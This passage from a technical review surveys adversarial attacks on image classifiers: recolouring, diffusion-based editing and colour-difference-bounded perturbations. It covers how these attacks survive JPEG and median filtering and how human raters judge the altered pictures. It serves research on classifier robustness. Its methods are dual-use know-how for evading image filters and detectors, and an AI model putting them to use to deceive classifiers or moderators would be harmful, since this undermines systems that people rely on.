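The comparison also favours NCF because the HSV shift and ColorFool return the first picture that fools the substitute, while NCF considers 500 recolourings and keeps the one that fools it most strongly. A fairer test of whether real colour distributions help would also try 500 hue shifts and keep the one that fools the substitute most strongly.

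### Why smooth colour changes survive image filters

Some defenders filter every picture before classifying it, to try to remove adversarial noise. Smooth colour changes usually survive such filters better than fine noise does, because the filters work by smoothing out small differences between neighbouring pixels.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, and it rounds the fine patterns much more coarsely because people hardly notice them. If noise on a plain wall alternates between +4 and −4 from pixel to pixel, its largest pattern has an amount of about 26. At a medium quality setting, the rounding step for that pattern is typically 99, so JPEG rounds the amount to 0 and the noise disappears. For the uniform shade of a colour channel,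 the step is only about two levels out of 255. If an attacker changes the channel by 20 levels across the whole wall, rounding moves the result by about one level at most.

A median filter replaces each value with the middle value among its neighbours. If eight of nine neighbouring values are 50 and noise has raised the ninth to 66, the median is 50, so the filter removes the noise. If an attacker has raised all nine to 66, the median is also 66, so the filter affects a recoloured region only near its edges.

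Reducing the number of bits per channel rounds every value to the nearest of a few levels. This removes changes that are small compared with the gaps between levels, whatever their pattern, so whether a change survives depends more on its size than on its smoothness.

Bhattad and colleagues applied these filters to adversarial images made to fool ResNet-50. The table compares cAdv with two additive attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD.

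| Filter | Carlini and Wagner | BIM | cAdv, k = 1 | cAdv, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 11.5% | 12.7% | 52.3% | 42.6% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 14.5% | 21.6% | 50.5% | 40.8% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 22.0% | 34.3% | 36.3% | 34.3% |
| 4 bits per channel | 12.0% | 28.6% | 47.8% | 38.4% |
| 5 bits per channel | 30.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 69.7% |

JPEG and the larger median filter show the expected pattern, although they still undid at least about half of cAdv's successes. BIM survived better than cAdv with 5 bits, where the gaps between levels are about 8 steps wide. BIM changed some values by about 13 steps, so much of its noise was large enough to survive the rounding. With 4 bits, the gaps are 17 steps wide, and most of BIM's successes disappeared.

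ColorFool was more robust to filtering. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried several strengths of the same three filters and reported the setting that most reduced each attack's success. ColorFool and the HSV shift still succeeded on more than 60% of pictures for every dataset and network. The filters restored the original label on around 70% of the pictures from two of the additive attacks.

Filters can also help detect an attack, because a large change in the classifier's output after filtering suggests that the image was altered. Shamsabadi and colleagues set the detection threshold to flag 5% of unaltered images. Among scene photographs altered to fool ResNet-50, the method detected between 81% and 99% of those from four additive attacks, but only 25% of those from ColorFool.

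*Natural Color Fool* reports that JPEG compression helped its attack, raising VGG-19's error rate on recoloured pictures made with Inception-v3 from 57.7% to 62.6%. Compression also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures, from 11.4% to 17.4%. JPEG had apparently damaged details the network needed while leaving the new colours in place. Converting the pictures to grey lowered the error rate on recoloured pictures to 37.9% but raised it on unaltered ones to 26.7%.

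### Diffusion attacks since 2025

Most of the newer attacks of this kind edit pictures with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. An attacker can add some noise to a photograph and steer the model as it removes that noise. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that favour a wrong class at each step, pull a PGD-altered picture back towards natural images, or aim for the boundary between two classes. These edits may change texture and shape as well as colour.

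Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, introduced AdvDiffEdit, which needs only the classifier's label, like the HSV shift. It adds noise to a compressed form of the picture and tries up to 50 noise patterns until one leads to a wrong label. After refining that pattern, it removes the noise and, if the label is right again, repeats the process with less noise. This takes about 1,000 queries and 24 seconds per picture. They compared it with the older colour attacks and with DiffAttack, a diffusion attack that uses gradients, on 1,000 pictures made for ResNet-50:

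| Attack | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 41.6% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| NCF | 89.6% | 71.4% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| AdvDiffEdit | 96.8% | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 75.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

NCF nearly matched the diffusion attacks on MobileNet-v2, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, but fell well behind on the two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network the target uses would therefore do better to change texture and shape as well as colour. But the edits have to be fairly strong, since AdvDiffEdit succeeded on only about 5% of pictures when Wang and Cullina limited the noise to 30% of the full schedule, compared with about 94% at a limit of 60%.

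Diffusion attacks thus involve a trade-off like ColorFool's. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats staying close to the original and fooling the classifier as conflicting goals, and optimises for them in two separate stages.

*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) edits the main object in a picture and keeps the background. It finds the object using the diffusion model's attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that correspond to a word such as "lorikeet". ColorFool does almost the reverse in a portrait, leaving the person unchanged and recolouring the wall behind.

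Editing the whole picture fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of pictures and editing only the object fooled it on 99.2%, but editing a random region fooled it on only 84.6%. This supports Shamsabadi and colleagues' idea that some regions matter more to a classifier than others, although the edits here were not limited to colour.

Zhao, Liang and colleagues also retested the colour attacks under a stricter definition of success, which required the altered picture to stay close to the original. They measured closeness by PSNR, which is high when pixel values have changed little, and set the cut-off at 22. NCF's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 89.9% to 1.6%, and cAdv's from 97.3% to 78.6%. A PSNR of 22 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255, while NCF's average PSNR of 14.7 corresponds to about 47. The test therefore rejects almost any strong recolouring, however natural it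 looks. The results confirm that NCF depends on large changes, while cAdv can usually fool the network it attacks with much smaller ones.

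## Limiting a perturbation by perceived colour difference

Other attacks can change each pixel separately and use a colour space only to measure the resulting colour difference, with either Lab distance or its refinement, CIEDE2000.

### The CIEDE2000 formula

The CIE published CIEDE2000 in 2001 to correct the places where Lab distance disagrees with people's judgements. The formula splits the difference between two colours into lightness, chroma and hue, divides each part by a weight, and adds a correction for blues:

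ΔE₀₀ = √( (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H) )

The full version includes three more constants for unusual viewing conditions, which are normally 1. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, set out the calculation in the order a program would run it. It begins by stretching the green-red axis for colours near grey:

a′ = (1 + G) a, where G = 0.5 (1 − √(C̄⁷ / (C̄⁷ + 25⁷)))

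C̄ is the average Lab chroma of the two colours. Near grey, G is almost 0.5, so a faint pink or green tint counts for up to 50% more than in Lab. Above a chroma of about 50, G is practically 0. The program then works out chroma C′ and hue h′ from a′ and b, and takes three differences:

ΔL′ = L₂ − L₁

ΔC′ = C′₂ − C′₁

ΔH′ = 2 √(C′₁ C′₂) sin(Δh′/2)

ΔH′ converts the angle between two hues into a distance, which is larger for vivid colours than for dull ones. The weights use averages over the two colours, marked with a bar:

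S_L = 1 + 0.015 (L̄ − 50)² / √(20 + (L̄ − 50)²)

S_C = 1 + 0.045 C̄′

S_H = 1 + 0.015 C̄′ T

T = 1 + 0.32 cos(3h̄ + 6°) + 0.24 cos(2h̄) − 0.20 cos(4h̄ − 63°) − 0.17 cos(h̄ − 30°)

S_L is 1 at a lightness of 50 and rises to about 1.75 at black and white, so differences in lightness count most in the mid-tones. Lab exaggerates differences between vivid colours, and S_C corrects this. S_C is 5.5 at a chroma of 100, so a chroma difference of 5.5 units counts as 1. S_H makes the same correction for hue differences, and T adjusts S_H because people tell some hues apart more easily than others.

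The last correction concerns blues:

R_T = −2 √(C̄′⁷ / (C̄′⁷ + 25⁷)) sin(60° exp(−((h̄ − 275°)/25°)²))

R_T is close to 0 except for fairly vivid blues, with a hue near 275°. For these colours, a change counts for less if chroma and hue angle move in the same direction and more if they move in opposite directions. This partly corrects for the fact that a blue of constant Lab hue looks more purple as its chroma falls.

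The formula is easy to program incorrectly. Sharma and colleagues found errors in several online implementations, some from reputable sources, even though these passed the official test examples. One common mistake is to drop the signs of ΔC′ and ΔH′, which affects only the blue term. For one of their test pairs, two vivid blues, the correct difference is 2.04, but a program that ignores the signs returns 1.00.

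The formula also has small jumps. When two hues are almost exactly 180° apart, a tiny change can shift their average hue by 180°. For one near-grey pair, moving b by 0.0001 raises the colour difference from 7.18 to 7.22. These jumps are probably too small to disrupt a gradient-based attack.

### Equal noise on a green patch

In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) illustrated the case for this measure with a vivid green square, RGB (15, 240, 15). They added random noise of up to 15 steps either way to the green channel of one copy, and the same noise to the blue channel of another. Only the noise in the green channel is visible.

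The table shows the calculation for the largest upward change, 15 steps, on their green and on a mid-grey of (128, 128, 128). The middle three rows show each part divided by its weight.

| | Green patch, +15 green | Green patch, +15 blue | Grey, +15 green | Grey, +15 blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lab distance | 7.2 | 2.2 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Lightness part | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Chroma part | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 7.7 |
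| Hue part | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIEDE2000 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 7.7 |

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that people cannot see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. By this rule, the green noise is visible at its peaks, while the blue noise stays below the threshold of visibility.

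Changing blue barely affects the patch's lightness because blue contributes so little luminance. The change alters chroma and hue, but CIEDE2000 gives both much less weight for such a vivid colour. Plain Lab distance also ranks the two changes correctly, with a ratio of about 3, compared with nearly 7 for CIEDE2000. The grey gets no such reduction, and the same blue change produces a CIEDE2000 difference about 16 times as large there as on the green.

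### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

Zhao and colleagues built two attacks on CIEDE2000, both named after "perceptual colour". To score a whole picture, they calculate ΔE₀₀ at every pixel and combine the results as an L2 norm:

C₂ = √( Σ ΔE₀₀² )

PerC-C&W changes one term of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The original minimises ‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ f(x′), where x′ is the altered picture, and the new version minimises

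C₂(x, x′) + λ f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ )

The term f works like ReColorAdv's logit loss, but for a chosen wrong label t, so it is positive until t has the highest score. κ sets how large a lead the attacker requires for t. Any lead is enough when κ is 0, but when κ is 40 the classifier must be very confident in the wrong label.

If the weight λ is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack makes needlessly visible changes. A good value differs greatly between pictures, so the attack runs a binary search over λ, with up to nine rounds of 1,000 gradient steps each.

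PerC-AL, where AL stands for "alternating loss", does without λ:

1. Start from the original picture.
2. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, take a step that lowers the classification loss for that label.
3. If it does, take a step that lowers C₂ instead.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to 8-bit values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and return the picture with the lowest C₂ among those that fooled the classifier.

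The picture therefore crosses back and forth over the boundary between two labels. The steps shrink as the attack proceeds, so each crossing can be closer to the original. The idea comes from DDN, an earlier attack that adjusts a limit on the RGB L2 norm depending on whether the current picture fools the classifier.

Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 pictures with ImageNet labels. Each attack tried to make Inception-V3 assign a chosen wrong label, and all of them succeeded on every picture. The table gives the average change for each attack at its largest budget. L2 uses pixel values from 0 to 1, while L∞ uses values from 0 to 255.

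| Attack | Gradient steps | L2 | L∞ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL's changes were 23% larger than Carlini and Wagner's when measured in RGB, but half as large when measured by colour difference. With only 100 steps, it reached a C₂ of 69.49, close to what PerC-C&W reached with thousands of steps.

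Viewers may not be able to see the improvement. The images are 299 × 299 pixels, so a C₂ of 114.36 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.38 per pixel, and 57.10 to 0.19. Both are well below the threshold of 1, although individual pixels may exceed it. Zhao and colleagues accept that the advantage may be slight when changes are this small, but expect it to matter more when the attacker wants the classifier to make an error with high confidence. In an untargeted test with κ at 40, C₂ was 241.92 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 115.17 for PerC-AL, or about 0.81 and 0.39 per pixel.

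Rony and colleagues checked the published PerC-AL code against the test pairs of Sharma and colleagues, and found that its CIEDE2000 function returned wrong values and gradients. If the same code produced the table, the colour differences (C₂) are only approximate and may make the PerC attacks look better than they are, because those attacks minimised the faulty measure directly. The success rates and RGB norms do not depend on this function.

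### Transfer, and the trouble with grey areas

Zhao and colleagues tested whether larger RGB changes fool other networks more often, using the 767 pictures that Inception-V3 and three other networks all classified correctly. The table shows how many of the pictures made to fool Inception-V3, with κ at 40, also fooled each of the other networks.

| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
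| Carlini and Wagner | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

The gains are small. On GoogLeNet, PerC-C&W fooled about 36 pictures, compared with 24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and on ResNet-152 it fooled one more picture than DDN. An iterated version of Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack transferred better than all four, at up to 10.6%, but its C₂ was 576. An attacker who depends on transfer would do much better to recolour the whole picture, as ACE does with its colour curves.

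The PerC images also remained adversarial more often than their RGB counterparts after JPEG compression or a reduction in bits per channel. PerC-C&W beat the original C&W attack in every setting, and PerC-AL consistently beat DDN.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neither RGB noise nor their own works well in smooth areas of low saturation. As the grey columns above show, no channel of a grey pixel can change by 15 steps with only a small colour difference. A grey wall also has no texture to hide the noise. In a photograph of an overcast sky over a concrete road, measuring by colour difference therefore gives the attacker little extra room to change the pixels.

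A partial remedy is to multiply each pixel's colour difference by 1 − σ before summing, where σ measures how much the pixel values vary in the surrounding 3 × 3 square, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes in grass or gravel then count less than the same changes in a clear sky, so the attack moves noise out of the smooth areas.

### Simpler and more general versions

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* keeps to plain Lab distance, because CIEDE2000 is not a straight-line distance in any colour space and is harder to optimise. With plain Lab, each step of the attack has a simple formula:

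x′ = x + α g / ‖g‖₂

Here x holds a pixel's three Lab values, and g is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to them. Every pixel moves exactly α units in Lab, in the direction that most improves the attacker's objective. This treats pixels more evenly than C₂, which allows a few large differences if the rest are small.

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* reports that five such steps fooled Inception-V3 on all 100 test pictures, as did five repetitions of the one-step RGB attack. Ten steps made the network label every picture a coffee mug. The conversion from Lab added only about 6% to the running time on an ordinary processor. A variant that multiplies α by the strength of nearby edges spared the smooth areas but lowered both success rates to 91%.

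Plain Lab distance is simpler, but it overstates the visibility of changes such as the blue noise on the green patch, so an attack limited by it makes less use of the perturbations that are hardest to see.

Rony and colleagues designed an attack, ALMA, that can minimise almost any distance, including CIEDE2000. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for minimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Here, it minimises the colour difference while requiring a wrong label to outscore the correct one. Like PerC-C&W, ALMA adds a weighted penalty for failing to fool the classifier, but it updates the weight at every step. The weight rises while the label is still correct and falls once it is wrong, and a running average smooths these changes.

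They compared three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an undefended ResNet-50, measuring colour difference on a smaller scale than C₂. The median colour difference was 0.13 for ALMA and 1.07 for PerC-AL, each with 1,000 steps. The errors in PerC-AL's code may explain part of that gap. But their own Carlini-Wagner attack with CIEDE2000, which is similar in design to PerC-C&W, needed 0.80 even with a budget of 9,000 steps, so better optimisation matters too. On two adversarially trained versions of the network, ALMA needed about ten times as much colour difference, 1.34 and 1.46.

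### Moving colour and leaving brightness alone

People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, which is why JPEG and video formats store colour more coarsely. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, used this to hide an attack without calculating any colour difference. They convert the picture to YUV and leave the luma, Y, unchanged. The attack then replaces each pixel's two colour values, U and V, with those from a nearby point, which it chooses by gradient descent. If that point falls between pixels, the attack blends the values of the four nearest ones.

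A little red may spill over the edge of a red car on a grey road, but the edge stays sharp because the attack does not shift Y. On 903 pictures with ImageNet labels, the attack fooled Inception-V3 96.1% of the time, or 86.8% when each shift had to be shorter than one pixel. The shorter shifts gave an LPIPS of 0.008, against 0.013 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. In a small viewing test, people judged 78% of the altered pictures identical to the originals, compared with 87% of unaltered ones.

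This attack has the same weakness as the PerC attacks, since changing U and V has no effect where neighbouring pixels share the same colour. Aydin and colleagues excluded 97 of the original 1,000 pictures, and 1,467 of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, because they were not colourful enough, so the success rates apply only to colourful pictures.

Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, had made the opposite choice. They argued that ordinary attacks leave distracting coloured speckles, so they reduced the noise in U and V and strengthened the attack to compensate, which put more of the change into Y. This lowered the RGB L2 norm by 22% on average, though some of the reduction came from fading the noise towards the edges of the picture. The two results are compatible, because a small shift of existing colours looks different from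 random coloured dots. But L2 in RGB is a poor measure of visibility, and Aksoy and Temizel did not test their pictures on viewers.

Recent attacks on physical objects use Lab distance more loosely. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents printed patches that run along the edge of a traffic sign. Training penalises a patch if its average Lab colour is too far from the average colour around it, while separate texture penalties handle finer details. An average suits a printed sticker because printing and photography would alter individual pixel colours anyway. However, a patch of red and green stripes could match a dull brown background on average and still be obvious, so the texture penalties are also needed to hide a patch.

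### From single pixels to a whole picture

Colour-difference formulas predict how people judge two samples side by side. *Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002) describes how observers compared the difference between two coloured samples with the difference between two standard ones, under fixed viewing conditions, and how researchers then fitted formulas to the results. Luo warns that a formula fitted to one set of data may do worse on another, partly because the sets use samples of different sizes. The published standard also covers the difference between two colour stimuli, according to BSI, the British standards body. A pixel in an image is seen in very different conditions, surrounded by thousands of other pixels.

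C₂ combines such judgements without taking into account where the differences are. If 10,000 scattered pixels each differ by 1, C₂ is 100, and probably nobody would notice. If 100 pixels each differ by 10, C₂ is also 100, but if those pixels form a square in a clear sky, they make a visible spot. Arrangement matters even when every pixel changes by the same amount. Making alternate pixels of a wall 2 units lighter and darker gives nearly the same C₂ as making its left half 2 units lighter and its right half 2 units darker, but the first change produces a fine grain that the eye tends to blend, while the second creates an edge down the middle.

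The texture weights of Zhao and colleagues and the edge weights in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* both partly correct for this by taking a pixel's neighbours into account. But they use the texture of the original picture rather than the pattern of the noise, so neither would distinguish the fine grain from the edge down the wall.

C₂ can also overstate how noticeable a change is. Tinting a whole 299 × 299 image by 2 units gives a C₂ of 598, more than ten times PerC-AL's average, but a viewer who has never seen the original would have little reason to suspect a faint, even tint. A high C₂ therefore does not show that people would notice anything wrong. For a low C₂ to be good evidence that a change is invisible, the largest differences must also be small.

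## Whether people notice the changed colours

Attacks that recolour a picture usually change it so much that people would easily notice if they compared it with the original. But most viewers never see the original, so they can only judge whether the colours look plausible, which depends on what the picture shows.

### Objects with a colour of their own

Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, gave 30 students the names of 48 objects and ten seconds to list three visual features of each. The students then named each object's typical colour. Some of the results were:

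| Object | Typical colour | Agreed on the colour | Listed the colour first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Yellow | 100% | 90% |
| Stop sign | Red | 100% | 80% |
| Sports car | Red | 100% | 23% |
| Chair | Brown | 90% | 0% |
| Dog | Brown | 80% | 0% |
| Bird | Brown | 23% | 3% |

Tanaka and Presnell call an object's colour diagnostic when people both agree on it and mention it first when describing the object. Red is not diagnostic of sports cars by this definition, because all the students in their study called it the typical colour but few thought of it first. In their later experiments, students identified objects with a diagnostic colour faster in that colour than in grey or in a wrong colour. Colour made no difference to how fast they identified the other objects.

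*The role of color information on object recognition* (Bramão, Reis and colleagues, 2011) combined 35 experiments with 1,535 participants and found that colour helps people recognise objects. Some earlier researchers had concluded that recognition relies on shape alone, because they found people no slower to recognise a purple banana than a yellow one. Across the combined experiments, the average benefit of colour was 0.28 standard deviations. It was 0.43 for objects with a diagnostic colour, such as lemons, and 0.18 for objects without one, such as chairs. The shape bias that Hosseini and Poovendran relied on is therefore real, but it is weaker for objects with a diagnostic colour.

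Recolouring might also pass as natural because of colour constancy, the tendency of human vision to discount the colour of the light. A white shirt looks white under a yellowish lamp and under a blue sky, although the light reaching the eye is very different. Viewers are also used to photographs with a yellow or blue cast. An attack that tints the whole image slightly could benefit from this tolerance.

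A large shift in hue probably can't pass for a change in lighting. A coloured lamp multiplies the red, green and blue light from every surface by roughly the same three factors, so it tints a grey road as well as the grass beside it. A hue shift on its own leaves pure greys unchanged, even when it turns the grass brick red, and no ordinary lamp would have that effect. Adjusting red, green and blue with separate curves, as ACE does, can imitate a change of light more closely.

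People also remember the colours of many common things. Keha, Henik and Kalanthroff (2026), in *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, asked 298 people in the UK to match words with one of eleven colours and to rate the strength of each association from 0 to 100. They listed the words for which at least 75% of people chose the same colour and the average strength was at least 75. The list includes sky and sea (blue), grass, leaf and frog (green), clouds (white) and concrete (grey). People would therefore probably notice that the purple frog's colour had been changed.

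Keha and colleagues then tested the associations indirectly. Participants named the colour of a word on a screen, and took 27 milliseconds longer when a word from the list had the wrong colour. For words that had missed the thresholds, the delay was only 7 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from chance. The words did not include skin, which ColorFool never recolours.

### Recognisable, unmodified or invisible

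Recognising an object does not stop people from noticing its colour. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* points out that oddly coloured objects stand out and are likely to attract attention in a scene. Papers that call an attack's images "natural" or "imperceptible" can mean quite different things by it, and each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | What the viewer sees | Question for the viewer |
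|---|---|---|
| The object is still recognisable | The altered picture | What does this show? |
| The picture looks unmodified | The altered picture | Has anyone edited this? |
| The change is invisible | The altered picture and the original | Can you see a difference? |

A red car that an attacker has turned blue is still recognisable and may look unmodified, but anyone comparing the two pictures would see the change. A purple frog is also recognisable, but it looks modified even without the original for comparison. The PerC attacks add faint noise that is meant to be invisible even when the two pictures are compared, so the altered picture should also be recognisable and look unmodified.

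People recognised nearly all the negatives of traffic signs, but nobody would have taken them for ordinary photographs. In the viewing test of the chroma-shift attack, people judged whether pictures were identical to their originals, which is a stricter standard than a recolouring attack has to meet. Recolouring attacks depend on their pictures looking unmodified, and for years their inventors tested this on small groups or not at all.

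### A definition that people can test

Fazlija and colleagues wrote the requirement into a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. It starts from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, c, which the classifier f gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that has no norm limit on pixel values, and the resulting image x′ must meet three conditions:

1. Meaning: argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x′)
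2. Success: f(x′) ≠ argmax_y P_H(y | x′)
3. Appearance: | E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)] | ≤ Δ

P_H(y | x) is the share of people who would give image x the label y, so the argmax is the most popular label. The first condition requires the most popular label to be the same for both pictures, and the second requires the classifier's label to differ from it. R_H is a person's rating of how real or modified a picture looks, E is the average, and Δ is the largest difference that still counts as negligible.

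The third condition compares attacked pictures with real pictures of the same kind, rather than with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, small and badly lit, so an attacked picture can have those faults and still pass. Fazlija and colleagues call this condition "Δ-imperceptibility", although it only requires an attacked picture to look as unmodified as real ones do. The change may still be visible beside the original.

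Because the condition concerns averages, it applies better to an attack as a whole than to a single picture. An attack could meet the condition with a few garish images if many others were convincing. In the experiments, raters judged only whether pictures looked modified and did not label what they showed, so the study tested the third condition and largely assumed the first.

### How 346 people rated six attacks

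Fazlija and colleagues tested the HSV shift, cAdv, Natural Color Fool (NCF) and three diffusion attacks: DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA. They ran each attack against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the same 2,966 ImageNet pictures, which they had chosen by hand to exclude watermarks, filters and other signs of editing.

Each attack had a separate group of raters, recruited online. Candidates first had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real pictures and 50 attacked ones, shown one at a time and mixed with six attention checks. The scale was −2 for "definitely modified", −1 for "probably modified", 0 for "unsure", +1 for "probably real" and +2 for "definitely real". Of 599 people invited, 346 produced usable ratings.

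An ordinary significance test would not suit the question. It can show that two averages differ, but failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few raters. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used equivalence testing, which starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin and requires evidence against it. If d is the average rating of real pictures minus that of attacked ones, an attack passes only if the data rule out both of these:

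d < −0.2

d > 0.2

Each of the two tests must give a p-value below 0.05. The ratings are not independent, because each person rates many pictures and several people may rate the same picture. A linear mixed-effects model accounts for this by allowing for differences between raters and between pictures.

The margin of 0.2 came from the first three experiments. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters for each attack and measured how much the groups' average rating of real pictures varied. In the HSV experiment, the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, about 0.2 either side of the overall average. A smaller gap could come from the choice of raters alone.

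| Attack | Success rate | Attacked pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

No attack passed. In every experiment, the gap was so far above the margin that the p-value for ruling out d > 0.2 was 1.000. All six would have failed even with a margin of 1, a full step on the scale.

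The colour attacks did badly even though raters were unsure about many real pictures, which they rated only about "probably real" on average. AdvPP and ACA made raters even more doubtful. Raters in those experiments gave the real pictures lower ratings and took about 23 minutes to finish instead of 18 or 19.

The HSV shift, the oldest and simplest of the six attacks, looked more convincing than the two later colour attacks, cAdv and NCF. Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as having subtle greyish colours, while cAdv left distinct coloured patches and NCF often put strong colours across the whole picture. But the HSV shift fooled the classifier on only about 420 pictures, and its rating comes from those. NCF's rating comes from a pool of more than 2,700, which probably included many pictures that a gentler attack could not have changed enough to fool the classifier.

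The results of Fazlija and colleagues suggest a trade-off between an attack's success rate and how convincing its images look, although the researchers conclude that the two do not correlate. AdvPP and the HSV shift had the lowest success rates and the best ratings, NCF had the highest success rate and the worst rating, and the rank correlation between success and rating across all six attacks is about −0.8. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with the trade-offs that ColorFool and cAdv showed on other networks.

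A seventh experiment, with 50 more raters, supports the same conclusion. It tested an attack that makes its pictures using other networks and is designed to find the smallest change that works. The pictures' average score was −0.518, almost the same as AdvPP's, but only 3.6% of them fooled the ResNet-50.

### A hard target and suspicious raters

These results may overstate how noticeable the attacks would be in ordinary use. The ResNet-50 was trained to resist small pixel changes, and for each class the researchers favoured the pictures it classified most confidently. Both choices force an attacker to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colours were less extreme in the original papers' sample images, and suggest that the ResNet-50's robustness may be one reason. The attacks' inventors may also have picked their best examples.

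The attacks targeted only one network. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave the attacked pictures to four other networks with ordinary training and counted how many each picture fooled. For the three colour attacks, the correlation between that count and the picture's human rating was between −0.03 and 0.08, so pictures that looked more obviously edited were no more likely to fool several networks. But because this check reused the same pictures, it can't show how the attacks would have looked if they had needed to fool only an undefended network.

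The raters also knew what to look for. The advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and under the instructions, unnatural colouring counted as a modification even when it was consistent across the picture. Half of the pictures they rated were attacked, and raters who did well could earn a place on a leaderboard. Somebody scrolling past a photograph would have much less reason to be suspicious. The results therefore suit a setting where a moderator or inspector is looking for tampering, and probably overstate how often a casual viewer would notice.

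### Why cAdv did better in its own study

Bhattad and colleagues had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about cAdv. They showed online workers an attacked picture and an unaltered one together for three seconds and asked which was realistic. They used 600 pairs for each attack, and at least ten people judged each pair. A score of 0.5 would mean people chose the attacked picture as often as the unaltered one.

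cAdv scored 0.473 with the same settings that Fazlija and colleagues later used, and Bhattad and colleagues concluded that workers had a hard time telling the pictures apart. Workers did slightly better than guessing, however. With 6,000 independent judgements, chance alone would typically move the score by less than 0.01, so a shortfall of 0.027 is unlikely to be an accident.

Differences in study design could explain why the later raters were so much harder to fool. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, which probably required smaller colour changes. Their viewers had three seconds for two pictures, while the later raters had no time limit and spent about six seconds on each picture. In three seconds, viewers may recognise a duck without having time to question the colour of its beak.

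The choice of pairs may also have hidden part of the effect. Workers chose attacked pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time, but attacked pictures of photocopiers only 30% of the time. The same preferences appeared for attacks with nearly invisible noise. If each pair had shown the same photograph before and after the attack, a liking for ducks could not have favoured either picture. The pairs therefore probably showed different subjects, and many people may have chosen the subject they found more realistic. Viewers who chose by subject four times in five, and correctly rejected the attacked picture the rest of the time, would still produce a score of 0.4.

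The study gives better evidence about how attacks compare. Pixel noise that changed values by at most about 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, scored only 0.332. cAdv's largest change averaged 0.448, yet its images were much harder to pick out. Large changes that follow the edges of objects are evidently less noticeable than noise of a similar size, even if a careful viewer can detect both.

### What automatic quality scores miss

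Human studies are slow, and each experiment by Fazlija and colleagues cost about £215 in payments to raters. Most inventors of colour attacks have relied on automatic scores instead. Shamsabadi and colleagues used NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph without needing the original. The scores below are for pictures made to fool ResNet-50:

| Pictures | Scenes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
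|---|---|---|---|
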